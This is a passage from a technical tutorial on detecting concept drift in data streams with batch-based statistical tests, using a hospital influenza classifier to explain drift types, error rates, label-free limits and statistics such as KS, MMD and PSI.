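# Detecting concept drift in data streams with batch-based tests, and what the tests guarantee

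## Streams, batches, drift and the two kinds of error

Concept drift detection is the task of deciding, from data that arrive over time, whether the process that generates them has changed. It matters most for machine-learning models already in use, because their accuracy depends on new data resembling the data they learned from. That resemblance can fade for ordinary reasons, and for medical devices the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

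The usual remedy is a monitor, a program that compares recent data with older data at intervals and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. It can raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

### A classifier that receives its data in daily batches

Suppose a hospital group's emergency departments treat 300 patients a day with a cough or a fever. A classifier uses each patient's intake record (age, temperature, oxygen saturation, symptoms, a few blood values) to predict whether a laboratory test for influenza will come back positive. The prediction is immediate, but the laboratory result arrives two days later. Every night a monitor compares the day's 300 records with 3,000 records from the ten days in October when the group validated the classifier.

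The patients form a data stream, a sequence of observations in time order with no fixed end. Each observation pairs an input X, here the intake record, with a label Y, here the laboratory result. A batch is a group of observations that arrive together or that the monitor tests together, such as one day's 300 records. The 3,000 October records are the reference sample, which is taken to represent the unchanged distribution.

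Concept drift is any change over time in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. This distribution equals P(X) · P(Y | X), where P(X) is the distribution of the inputs and P(Y | X) is the distribution of the label given the input, and either factor can change without the other. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. For example, if a chain of care homes starts sending its residents to the hospital, the patients become older, but a patient with a given record is as likely to have influenza as before. In real drift, P(Y | X) changes. For example, if the laboratory switches to a more sensitive test, patients arrive with the same records as before, but more of them test positive.

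Label shift is described by the other way of factoring the joint distribution, P(Y) · P(X | Y). The frequency of the labels changes, while the distribution of the inputs for each label stays the same. The standard example is the start of the influenza season, when more patients have influenza but it causes the same symptoms as before. Label shift normally changes both P(Y | X), which is real drift, and the distribution of the inputs. Suppose that 60% of influenza patients and 20% of other patients have a high fever. When 10% of patients have influenza, a patient with a high fever has it with probability 25%. When 30% of patients have influenza, that probability is 56%, and the share of patients with a high fever has risen from 24% to 32%.

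Authors define "concept drift" differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) use the term for any change in the joint distribution. Dolin and colleagues reserve it for a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same. *Frouros* (Céspedes Sisniega and López García, 2022), which describes a Python library of drift detectors, uses it for any change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) changes. Many papers also call a change in P(X) "virtual drift", but only some of them require P(Y | X) to stay fixed. A claim that a method "detects concept drift" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. The right response also depends on which distribution changed. According to *What Changed?* (2026), real drift, a change in P(Y | X),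 calls for retraining, but when only the inputs have changed, retraining wastes labels and can worsen the model's calibration (the match between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies).

Changes also differ in how they unfold over time. The switch to the new laboratory test is abrupt because it takes effect overnight. A change is gradual when old and new conditions coexist for a while, as when the hospital replaces its thermometers one department at a time and each batch mixes readings from both kinds. Cerqueira and colleagues separate this from incremental drift, in which a single distribution slides from one state to another, as with the readings of one ageing sensor. Changes can also recur. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) gives the example of public transport use on workdays and at weekends. Similarly, more parents bring children to the hospital on Saturdays, when family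 doctors are closed. These weekly changes count as drift by the definition, although nobody at the hospital would want an alarm about them.

How the monitor samples the stream affects what it can detect. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, point out that two samples from one source over the same period can differ in whether they contain drift because they were taken at different frequencies. A monitor that drew records only on weekdays would miss the children who come on Saturdays. Hinder and colleagues therefore define drift as a property of the process, not of a sample, and prove that it is present exactly when the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent. This is equivalent to some two time windows having different average distributions. A batch test compares only one pair of windows, and the difference may be between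 two others. If the hospital's children start coming in the evening instead of the morning, in the same numbers, the hourly distribution changes but the daily one does not, so no test on daily batches will find the change, however many patients there are.

### Testing one batch

Every batch differs from the reference sample, if only because it contains different patients. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. It tests a null hypothesis, a statement that the test either rejects or fails to reject. For the nightly monitor, the null hypothesis is that the batch and the reference sample come from the same distribution, and a test of that hypothesis is called a two-sample test. A null hypothesis can also allow for a tolerable change. Dolin and colleagues propose one under which the model's performance has fallen by no more than a margin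 the user sets beforehand.

The test then needs a statistic, a number computed from the data that tends to be larger when the null hypothesis is false. This example uses a single feature, whether the patient is over 65. In the reference sample, 900 of 3,000 patients (30%) are over 65, compared with 108 of 300 (36%) in tonight's batch. If both groups came from the same distribution, the difference between the two shares would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. The observed difference of 6 points is 2.15 times that standard deviation, and this ratio can serve as the statistic.

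The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. Here it is about 0.03. The hospital chooses a level α in advance, and the test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most α. The monitor therefore raises an alarm tonight if α = 0.05 but not if α = 0.01. The per-batch false-alarm rate is the probability of rejecting an unchanged batch, and α is the nominal bound on it. The bound holds if the p-value is correct, but here it is approximate because the calculation replaces the exact distribution of the difference with a normal curve. The calculation also assumes that patients are independent, which would be false if a family arrived together with the same virus.

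Using a distance between two samples as a test requires working out how large the distance gets by chance. Lu and colleagues call a statistic without this step meaningless for detecting drift. The distance-based detectors in the Frouros library return only a distance, and the user has to request a p-value separately, for instance from a permutation test. Practitioners usually skip this step with the population stability index (PSI), a popular measure of the difference between two histograms, and compare it with a fixed threshold. In the simulations of *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), PSI gave frequent false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 observations, and its false-alarm behaviour was noticeably more stable on larger ones. This is probably because the histogram of a small batch varies a lot by chance, which a fixed threshold doesn't take into account.

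The opposite error is the missed change, and power is the probability that the test rejects when a given change has occurred. Suppose the care homes have raised the share of patients over 65 from 30% to 36%. At level 0.05 the nightly test has power of about 57%, so it misses this change on about 43% of nights. At level 0.01 the power drops to about 34%. A night without an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that the share has not changed.

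Larger batches give the test more power. If the hospital pooled a week of patients into one batch of 2,100, the test at level 0.05 would detect the same change with probability above 99%, but it would run only once a week. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found the same pattern with two monitoring libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on classifiers of aerial and satellite images. Detection rates generally rose with window size, though the increase varied considerably between models and methods, and larger windows took longer to fill.

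A p-value is also not the probability that nothing has changed. If one night in a hundred follows a real change of the size above, and the test runs at level 0.05 with 57% power, the hospital should expect about five false alarms and 0.6 true ones over a hundred nights. Roughly nine alarms in ten would then be false, even though the test raises an alarm on only 5% of the nights without a change.

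### Batch tests and one-at-a-time detectors

The nightly monitor is a batch detector. It stores a reference sample, takes in a batch and returns a statistic or a p-value. Much of the older work on data streams instead uses detectors that keep a small running summary and update it after every observation. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which tracks the classifier's running error rate, issues a warning when that rate climbs about two standard deviations above its lowest point, and declares drift at three. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent values, checks different splits of it into an older and a newer part, and shortens the window when the means of the two parts differ by too much.

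A one-at-a-time detector can raise an alarm in the middle of the day. The nightly test must wait for the batch to close, and if the change began at noon, half of the batch comes from the old distribution and dilutes the change. But DDM needs a label for every patient, and the hospital's labels arrive two days late. Its thresholds are also hard to interpret as error rates. Gama and colleagues attach confidence levels of 95% and 99% to the warning and drift thresholds, but those figures describe a single comparison, and DDM would make 300 of them a day. With a batch test, one knows how many tests one has run.

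Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 one-at-a-time detectors on seven real data streams into which they had injected changes at known points. They ranked the detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes found. For abrupt changes, ADWIN's average rank was 4.1 when a class became rarer or one feature lost its high values, and 7 to 8 when the labels or the features swapped places. DDM's ranged from 6.0 to 11.4. SEED and STEPD were the most consistent. STEPD is close to a batch test, since after each observation it compares the error rate in the most recent window with the overall error rate. The ranking may not carry over to the hospital, because Cerqueira and colleagues supplied every label immediately and shuffled each stream beforehand to remove existing drift, which also removed the weekly and seasonal cycles.

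### What a guarantee can be about

A guarantee is a bound that someone has proved under stated conditions, so good experimental results alone don't provide one. *What Changed?* reports that its monitor made no errors in 40 runs on synthetic streams, but calculates that the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. Proved bounds also address quite different questions, though all of them are called guarantees.

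If tonight's patients come from the same distribution as the reference sample, the level of the test bounds the chance of an alarm on that single batch, provided the test's assumptions hold. It does not bound the chance of missing a change.

Tests that each meet their guarantee can still produce many false alarms over a whole stream. At level 0.05, the hospital should expect about 18 in a year of nightly tests in which nothing changes. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* observes that researchers mostly evaluate detectors on single-shot tests, whereas in continuous use the alerts accumulate until engineers ignore them or switch them off. A guarantee for the stream has to bound a different quantity, such as the probability of at least one false alarm over all the batches (the stream-wide false-alarm probability) or the expected time to the first false alarm (the average run length). "False alarm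 rate" can refer to any of several quantities, so readers have to check which one a paper means. Cerqueira and colleagues, for example, use it for the number of false alarms per unit of time.

The detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm, and it depends on the test's power. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 30% to 36% and stays there, the nightly test takes about two nights on average to raise an alarm at level 0.05 and about three at level 0.01. Proofs about delay are harder to obtain than proofs about false alarms. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) controls false alarms under continuous monitoring, but bounds the detection time only under further conditions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines the average time to alarm separately for each sequence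 of changed distributions. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because the delay depends on the size of the change. If the share rose only to 31%, the nightly test at level 0.05 would raise an alarm on about 7% of nights, compared with 5% if nothing had changed.

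## Deciding which distribution to test

The hospital's nightly monitor compares patients' intake records, but it could instead compare laboratory results, the classifier's predictions, the classifier's errors, or intake records and laboratory results jointly. Each choice gives the test a different null hypothesis. A test has no power against a change that leaves its null hypothesis true, so this choice determines which changes the monitor will miss regardless of the test statistic or batch size.

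### Five quantities and three changes

An input test has the null hypothesis that P(X) is the same in the batch and the reference sample. An output test has the null hypothesis that the distribution of the model's predicted classes or probabilities is the same in both. Neither test needs labels. A label test compares P(Y), and a joint test compares P(X, Y). An error test compares the model's loss, the penalty for each wrong prediction, and usually only the average loss, called the risk. Label, joint and error tests all need labels.

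Suppose the only input, x, has a standard normal distribution, the label is positive when x is above 0, and the classifier has learned this rule exactly.

If the rule flips, so that the label is positive when x is below 0, the classifier's accuracy drops from 100% to 0%. Half of the labels are still positive, and the classifier still predicts "positive" half of the time. The inputs are still standard normal, so an input test at level 0.05 rejects with probability 0.05, however large the batch is.

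In the opposite case, the rule stays the same and the mean of x moves to 3, so the classifier is still right about every observation. An input test nevertheless rejects almost every time with ten observations. The share of positive labels rises from 50% to 99.9%, so label and output tests also reject on batches of ordinary size.

Covariate shift can make a classifier less accurate. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two inputs, where the label is positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. In the reference data x₁ lies between −1 and 0 and x₂ between −1 and 1, so a linear classifier that predicts "positive" exactly when x₂ is negative is always right. In the new data x₁ lies between 0 and 1. The rule has not changed, but the classifier is now always wrong.

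| Test | Needs labels | Rule flips (accuracy 100% → 0) | x moves to mean 3 (accuracy stays 100%) | x₁ changes sign (accuracy 100% → 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | no | misses | rejects | rejects |
| Outputs | no | misses | rejects | misses |
| Labels | yes | misses | rejects | misses |
| Error | yes | rejects | does not reject | rejects |
| Inputs and labels jointly | yes | rejects | rejects | rejects |

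Only the error test rejects in both harmful cases and does not reject in the harmless one. The joint test suits someone who wants to know about every change, but it will raise alarms about changes that need no response.

### What a monitor can detect without labels

Labels are often late or missing, so much recent work tries to detect drift without them. These methods cannot detect a change in P(Y | X) that leaves P(X) the same, as in the flipped rule. The model's outputs, its confidence and any prediction of its own error are all functions of X, so their distributions stay the same too. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this on data where only P(Y | X) changed, and none of its label-free measures changed at all in any window.

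*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) states the limit in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A test's power can exceed its level by at most this distance. In pure real drift, the distance between the input distributions is zero, so no label-free score does better than chance.

The bound is also useful when both factors change. Suppose the rule flips and x also moves by 0.05 standard deviations. For 300 observations the distance is about 0.33, so the bound limits the power of any label-free test at level 0.05 to about 38%. The best such test has power of about 22%. It would have the same power if the rule had not flipped, so its alarm is no evidence about the rule.

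Work from 2025 either accepts this limit or assumes that real drift does not happen. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) accept it. They state that without labels one can detect only covariate shift and changes that affect both P(X) and P(Y | X), and their algorithm tests whether P(X) has changed.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a method meant to raise an alarm only when the model has become less accurate. D3M measures how much the model disagrees with alternative models that fit the training data about as well. Before deployment, it draws many random versions of the model's last layer and makes predictions with each on a batch of held-out inputs. It records the highest rate of disagreement with the original model, and repeats this for many batches. In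 use, it computes the same maximum for each new batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the recorded values. If the inputs have not changed, the probability of an alarm is about α.

D3M can improve on an input test. When x moves to mean 3, all rules of the form "x is above some threshold near 0" agree on the new inputs, so D3M raises no alarm. But this depends on which alternative rules it allows. A rule that predicts "positive" only when x is between 0 and 2 differs from the true rule on 2.3% of the reference inputs and 84% of the new ones. If D3M allows such rules, it will raise an alarm although accuracy is still 100%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that with very complex model classes most shifts count as deteriorating.

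To connect disagreement with accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the labelling rule is the same in deployment as in training. This excludes real drift, and under the flipped rule D3M raises an alarm with probability only about α. Under the assumption, a loss of accuracy implies more disagreement if the true rule is among the allowed alternatives. Their lemma for the converse, that more disagreement implies a loss of accuracy, requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two input distributions and ε is an error tolerance. But if that distance is at most κ, the disagreement between two fixed models can't rise by more than κ, so no shift satisfies the condition. An alarm from D3M is a good reason to collect labels, but it does not establish that accuracy has fallen.

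The false-alarm bound is α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. It applies to an idealized D3M that searches all the allowed alternatives, while the practical version only samples them. Under the bound's definition, an alarm is false only if no allowed alternative disagrees with the model more on the new inputs than on the old ones, so the alarm about x at mean 3 would not count as false.

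A model's confidence is easier to monitor. *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for the DataEval software library, describes a detector that compares the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities (how evenly they are spread over the classes) between two samples. It warns that the detector may miss drift if the model stays confident when its predictions are wrong. It also recommends a reference sample separate from the training data, because models are usually more confident on data they were trained on. Using the training data as the reference may therefore cause false alarms.

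### When the error rate misleads

When labels are available, the obvious choice is to monitor the model's error rate. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) points out that P(Y | X) is not directly observable, so detectors usually infer changes in it from a classifier's performance. Their results therefore depend on the classifier, and they respond only to increases in error.

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues prove that error rises exactly when the model should be retrained, provided that the learning algorithm finds the best model given enough data and that the lowest achievable error is the same before and after the change. Without the second condition, error can rise when retraining would not help, or stay the same when it would. In the earlier example with the rule "x above 0", if random mistakes in the laboratory flip 10% of the labels, the classifier's error is 10%. If the laboratory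 becomes less careful and flips 20%, the error doubles, but the classifier is still the best one available, so retraining gains nothing. If instead the laboratory stops making mistakes and the threshold moves from 0 to 0.25, the old classifier is wrong on the 10% of inputs between the two thresholds. Its error rate is still 10%, but a retrained classifier would make no errors.

Covariate shift also raises the error rate in practice. Hinder and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on eleven benchmark datasets and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Covariate shift alone significantly reduced accuracy in all but two combinations of model and dataset. The results for those two, both on the same dataset, were inconclusive. *What Changed?* found that ADWIN, DDM and two related detectors raised alarms on streams in which only the inputs changed. An alarm from an error test indicates that the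 model is doing worse, but finding out why requires another test.

Scores of how well the labels fit the inputs can also keep the same distribution while the data change a great deal. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) scores pairs of jointly normal variables by their true conditional density and shows that both means can move along a certain line without changing the distribution of the scores. The score depends only on how far y lies from its expected value given x, and along this line y and its expected value move together. P(Y | X) is therefore unchanged, so this is pure covariate shift. Missing it is acceptable if the monitor is meant to protect the quality of predictions, but not if it is meant to detect any drift.

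### Linear Four Rates

The overall error rate counts false negatives and false positives together, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. Suppose 60 of the hospital's 300 patients have influenza. The classifier identifies 45 of them, misses 15, and wrongly flags 45 patients who don't have it. After a change, it identifies only 15, misses 45, and wrongly flags 15. It makes 60 mistakes in both cases, an error rate of 20%, but the share of influenza patients it finds has fallen from 75% to 25%. *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* (Wang and Abraham, 2015) uses these proportions in one of its simulations and introduces the Linear Four Rates method to detect such changes.

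The method is for classifiers with two classes, and it tracks four rates computed from the confusion matrix, the table that counts each combination of prediction and true label:

- the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the classifier finds;
- the true negative rate, the same share for actual negatives;
- the positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct;
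- the negative predictive value, the same share for negative predictions.

In the example, the true negative rate rises from 81% to 94%, the positive predictive value stays at 50%, and the negative predictive value falls from 93% to 83%. Three of the four rates change, but the error rate stays the same.

The null hypothesis is that all four rates are stable. Each new labelled observation affects two of them. The method multiplies the running value of each affected rate by a decay factor η, which Wang and Abraham set to 0.9, and adds 1 − η if the prediction was correct, so recent observations count most. If nothing has changed, the running value is a weighted sum of independent yes-or-no outcomes with a fixed success probability. The method simulates that sum many times, using the overall observed rate as the success probability, and takes extreme quantiles of the simulated values as bounds.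 When a running value crosses a warning bound, the method starts to store observations. When one crosses the wider detection bound, the method declares drift and retrains the classifier on the stored observations.

Wang and Abraham state that, under a stable concept, each rate triggers a false alarm once every 1/ε steps in the long run, where ε is the detection level. This false alarm rate is per step and requires independent observations. However, the algorithm cuts off a share ε at both the lower and upper ends, so the chance of crossing either bound is closer to 2ε for each rate. To limit false alarms across many tests, they suggest a correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides the level by the number of tests.

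In 100 simulated streams with the change described above, Linear Four Rates detected it within 200 steps in 91 streams, and DDM in none. When the true positive rate fell only from 90% to 80% and the overall error again stayed at 20%, Linear Four Rates detected the change in 16 streams and DDM in none. DDM monitors the overall error, which did not change, so it was expected to detect nothing. Wang and Abraham say that they chose the parameter settings to show their method's advantage, so the size of the gap is not reliable.

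The claim that the method can detect all possible variants of concept drift is too strong. The method replaces the joint distribution of inputs and labels with the joint distribution of predictions and labels, partly because tests on many inputs lose power. A change in the second distribution implies a change in the first, but the first can also change when the second does not. If the classifier begins to miss influenza in elderly patients and stops missing it in the same number of children, all four rates stay the same. To catch this, the hospital would have to compute the rates separately for each age group.

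### The prediction-uncertainty index

An error records only whether a prediction was wrong, not the probabilities the model gave. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the prediction-uncertainty index, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. For a patient given a 0.7 probability of influenza, the index is 0.3 if the patient had it and 0.7 if not. Despite its name, the index requires the true label.

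The paper relates the index to the error rate in two theorems. The first is that if correct and incorrect predictions never share a bin, two time windows with identical histograms of the index have the same error rate. This follows almost directly from the binning, because the error rate is the share of observations in the bins for incorrect predictions. The second is that windows with the same error rate can have different histograms. The longer preprint, *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024), proves this with an example in which both windows have an error rate of 50%. In one window, half of the observations have an index above 0.9 and half have one of at most 0.1. In the other, half are between 0.8 and 0.9 and half between 0.1 and 0.2.

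Lu and colleagues conclude that the index is at least as sensitive as the error rate, which is true of exact distributions but not of the power of a test on a finite sample. Their detector sorts the correct predictions into K bins, puts all mistakes into one more, and compares the counts in an older and a newer window with Pearson's chi-square test, which has K degrees of freedom. The preprint starts with K = 5. If only the error rate changes, the additional bins add noise but no signal. At level 0.05, the test with five degrees of freedom then has only about 55% power to detect a change that a chi-square test on the error rate alone would detect with 80% power. The index is the better choice when the model's confidence changes before its accuracy does.

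The detector builds its bins from the correct predictions in the older window, which is part of the data it tests. The counts in that window are therefore more even than chance would make them, and the chi-square distribution is only an approximation. The approximation improves as the window grows and the bins stabilize, but it can be poor for short windows, making the p-value unreliable.

The choice of split point is a bigger problem. The detector tries every way of dividing the data since the last alarm into an older and a newer window, and raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below the threshold. The smallest of many p-values is not a valid p-value. With 50 possible splits and a threshold of 0.001, the probability of a false alarm in one search could be as high as 5%, and the detector repeats the search whenever new data arrive. Lu and colleagues state that the threshold controls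 the error rate only for each pair of windows and that they do not correct for multiple comparisons.

Their experiments do not measure false alarms either. They report the accuracy of a classifier that is retrained after each alarm, and their detector ranked first in most comparisons with older detectors. The strictest of their three thresholds, 0.00001, ranked first more often than the loosest, 0.1. A simpler explanation is that the loose threshold caused too many unnecessary retrainings, though they interpret the result as a sign of high sensitivity. The hospital could avoid both problems by fixing the bins in advance on separate data and comparing each night's batch with the October sample, so that there is only one split.

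### Testing for harmful shifts

All of these tests ask whether something has changed at all, and with enough data they will reject for changes too small to matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, instead use a null hypothesis that allows for a tolerable change, as Dolin and colleagues do, and state it in terms of risk. Let R_S be the model's risk on the source distribution, which the reference sample represents, and R_T its risk on the new data. The null hypothesis is

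R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol,

where ε_tol is the tolerance. A shift is harmful if it violates this inequality and benign otherwise, whatever has happened to P(X) or P(Y | X). In a relative version, the limit is (1 + ε_tol) · R_S.

Suppose the classifier misclassified 10% of the 3,000 October patients and the hospital tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points. At level 0.05, the nightly test would raise an alarm at 56 or more errors among 300 patients. If the true error rate rose to 12%, it would do so on fewer than one night in a thousand, whereas a one-sided test for any increase would raise an alarm on about 31% of nights. If the rate rose to 20%, the test that allows for the tolerance would raise an alarm on about 73% of nights.

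The result depends on the chosen loss. With the plain error rate, the change that Linear Four Rates detected would count as benign, because the classifier made 60 mistakes both before and after it. If the hospital counts a missed influenza case as five times as bad as a false alarm, the average loss rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the change is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas require only that the loss be bounded, because rare, very large losses could otherwise make the true risk very different from the observed average.

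Their method also needs true labels for at least some of the new data, though these may arrive late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) keeps the same kind of null hypothesis but replaces the true error with an estimate. Its alarm depends only on the inputs, so it can't detect the flipped rule, which is as harmful as a shift can be.

When the data keep changing, the new risk changes too, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use the running risk, which is the average risk since monitoring began. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* does the same. Both use it in sequential tests, which remain valid however often one looks at the data. But the running risk responds slowly to change. If the error rate has been 10% for 300 nights and then jumps to 20%, the running risk takes another 300 nights to reach 15%. Until then the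 null hypothesis is still true, and rejecting it would be a false alarm. A hospital that wants to know the classifier's current performance should apply the tolerance to each batch or to a recent window.

The hospital's labels arrive two days late, so it has reason to run two tests. The first uses the batch from two days earlier to test whether the risk has risen by more than a tolerance, which is the question the hospital cares about most. The second tests the inputs in tonight's batch. It can give an earlier warning of some harmful changes, but it will also reject for harmless ones, so the hospital should confirm any alarm from this test with labels before retraining.

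## Testing one batch against a reference sample

Once the hospital has chosen which quantity to monitor, it needs a statistic that compares tonight's batch with the October sample, and a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Below, m is the number of records in the reference sample and n is the number in the batch. At the hospital, m = 3,000 and n = 300.

### Five statistics

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares one numerical feature. If F(x) is the share of reference records with a value of at most x, and G(x) is the same share in the batch, the statistic is the largest gap between them:

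D = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|.

If 62% of the October patients and 50% of tonight's had a temperature of at most 38°C, and no other temperature gives a larger gap, then D = 0.12. Only the order of the values matters, so the unit of measurement makes no difference. The statistic is much better at detecting a shift in the average than a change in spread. For a normally distributed feature, doubling the standard deviation gives a gap of 0.16, about the same as moving the mean by only 0.4 standard deviations. The statistic requires values that have an order, so it doesn't apply to a feature such as the reason for the visit.

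Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two records are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth σ. With x and x′ for two different reference records, and y and y′ for two different batch records, the statistic is

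MMD² = mean of k(x, x′) + mean of k(y, y′) − 2 · mean of k(x, y).

If both samples come from the same distribution, records are on average as similar across the samples as within them, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) statistic varies around zero. With a Gaussian kernel, its expected value is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so with enough data MMD can detect any change in distribution.

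On samples of ordinary size, the bandwidth σ determines which changes MMD finds. When σ is very large, MMD² is roughly the squared distance between the two means divided by σ², so the test misses a change in spread. When σ is very small, hardly any two records count as similar, and the statistic is mostly noise. The features' units also matter, because a feature with large values dominates the distance between records. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, MMD with a default kernel almost never detected a shift of 5 to 20 years in the ages of people in a census dataset with 14 features. The paper does not mention rescaling the features, one of which is a sampling weight in the hundreds of thousands. If that weight was not rescaled, a 20-year shift in age would have barely changed the distances.

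Least-squares density difference (LSDD) is the integral

LSDD = ∫ (p(x) − q(x))² dx,

where p and q are the densities of the reference distribution and the batch distribution. Estimating each density separately and then subtracting would combine the errors of both estimates. The method instead fits the difference p − q directly, as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps ψ₁, ψ₂, … centred on some of the data points. Let hᵢ be the average of bump ψᵢ over the reference records minus its average over the batch, and let Hᵢⱼ be the integral of ψᵢψⱼ. Least squares with a penalty λ on large weights gives the weights θ = (H + λI)⁻¹h, and the estimate of the integral is 2h·θ − θ·Hθ. The two kernel methods are close relatives. Up to a constant, MMD² with a Gaussian kernel is the same integral after smoothing both densities with a Gaussian of width σ/√2.

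A classifier can also serve as a test. The monitor labels the reference records 0 and the batch records 1, trains a classifier on half of the data to tell them apart, and measures its performance on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than guessing. Accuracy is a poor measure when the samples differ in size, because a classifier that always predicts "reference" would be right for 91% of the hospital's records. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random batch record gets a higher score than a random reference record. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 regardless of the sample sizes. The type of classifier limits which changes the test can find. For example, logistic regression on the raw features cannot separate two samples that have the same means but different spreads.

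The population stability index (PSI) compares histograms. With K bins, and with qₖ and pₖ for the shares of the reference sample and of the batch in bin k,

PSI = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) · ln(pₖ / qₖ).

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current borrowers resemble the ones whose records they used to build a credit model. PSI works for categories without an order.

These statistics predate their use in monitoring libraries. In their comparison of such libraries, Céspedes Sisniega and López García credit the KS test to Massey (1951), the MMD test to Gretton and colleagues (2012), LSDD to Bu and colleagues (2016) and the classifier test to Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016).

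### Thresholds from a large-sample formula

For some statistics, the distribution in the absence of change approaches a known curve as the samples grow, and a formula gives the threshold. If the feature is continuous and the records are independent, the KS test at level α rejects when

D > √(½ ln(2/α)) · √((m + n) / (m · n)).

At α = 0.05 the first factor is 1.36. For two samples of 200 the second factor is 0.1, so the test rejects when the gap exceeds about 0.136. The gap between two samples of 200 is always a multiple of 0.005, so the test rejects at a gap of 0.14 or more. When nothing has changed, a gap that large occurs about 4% of the time. For the hospital, which compares 300 records against 3,000, the threshold is 0.082.

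The formula fails for data with many ties. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, point out that on discrete data the distribution of the KS statistic depends on the underlying probabilities, so one threshold can't suit every feature. Suppose the hospital records only whether a patient is over 65. D is then the difference between the share of patients over 65 in the batch and the share in the reference sample. If the true share is 30% and hasn't changed, D exceeds 0.082 on only 0.3% of nights. The KS test is therefore also less likely to detect a real change. If the share rises to 36%, it raises an alarm on about 22% of nights, compared with 57% for the test of two proportions at the same nominal level.

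Very large samples cause a different problem, because a test can then detect changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose customers are 50% male at first and 50.5% male later, with 100,000 customers in each sample. If the first distribution is treated as known, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, correctly detecting a change that few banks would care about.

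### Why "alarm above 0.2" has no fixed error rate

*Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data-quality metrics for medical AI, gives a rule of thumb that a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 is a significant change. Potgieter and colleagues and du Pisanie and colleagues trace a version with a limit of 0.25 to Lewis's 1990s book on credit scoring. Neither rule depends on batch size. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) notes that people use such benchmarks without reference to type I or type II error rates.

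The error rate is easy to approximate. Suppose that nothing has changed and that the reference sample is so large that the qₖ are in effect known. Write pₖ = qₖ + dₖ. For small dₖ, ln(pₖ / qₖ) is about dₖ / qₖ, so

n · PSI ≈ n · Σₖ dₖ² / qₖ.

The right-hand side is Pearson's chi-square statistic, which for large n follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, or nine for ten bins. In a batch of 50, a PSI above 0.2 means n · PSI is above 10, and a chi-square variable with nine degrees of freedom exceeds 10 with probability 35%. In a batch of 100 it must exceed 20, which happens 1.8% of the time, and in a batch of 200 it must exceed 40, which happens less than once in 100,000 batches. With five bins instead of ten, the false-alarm rate for a batch of 50 falls to about 4%.

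The average PSI of an unchanged batch of n observations in K bins is about (K − 1)/n. For 50 observations in ten bins, that is 0.18, so a typical unchanged batch is close to the limit.

Potgieter and colleagues ran a million simulations of the stricter limit of 0.25 for each setting, using ten equally likely bins and known reference shares. In their moderate change, the PSI between the two true distributions is 0.1. The last column gives the chi-square threshold for a test at level 0.05.

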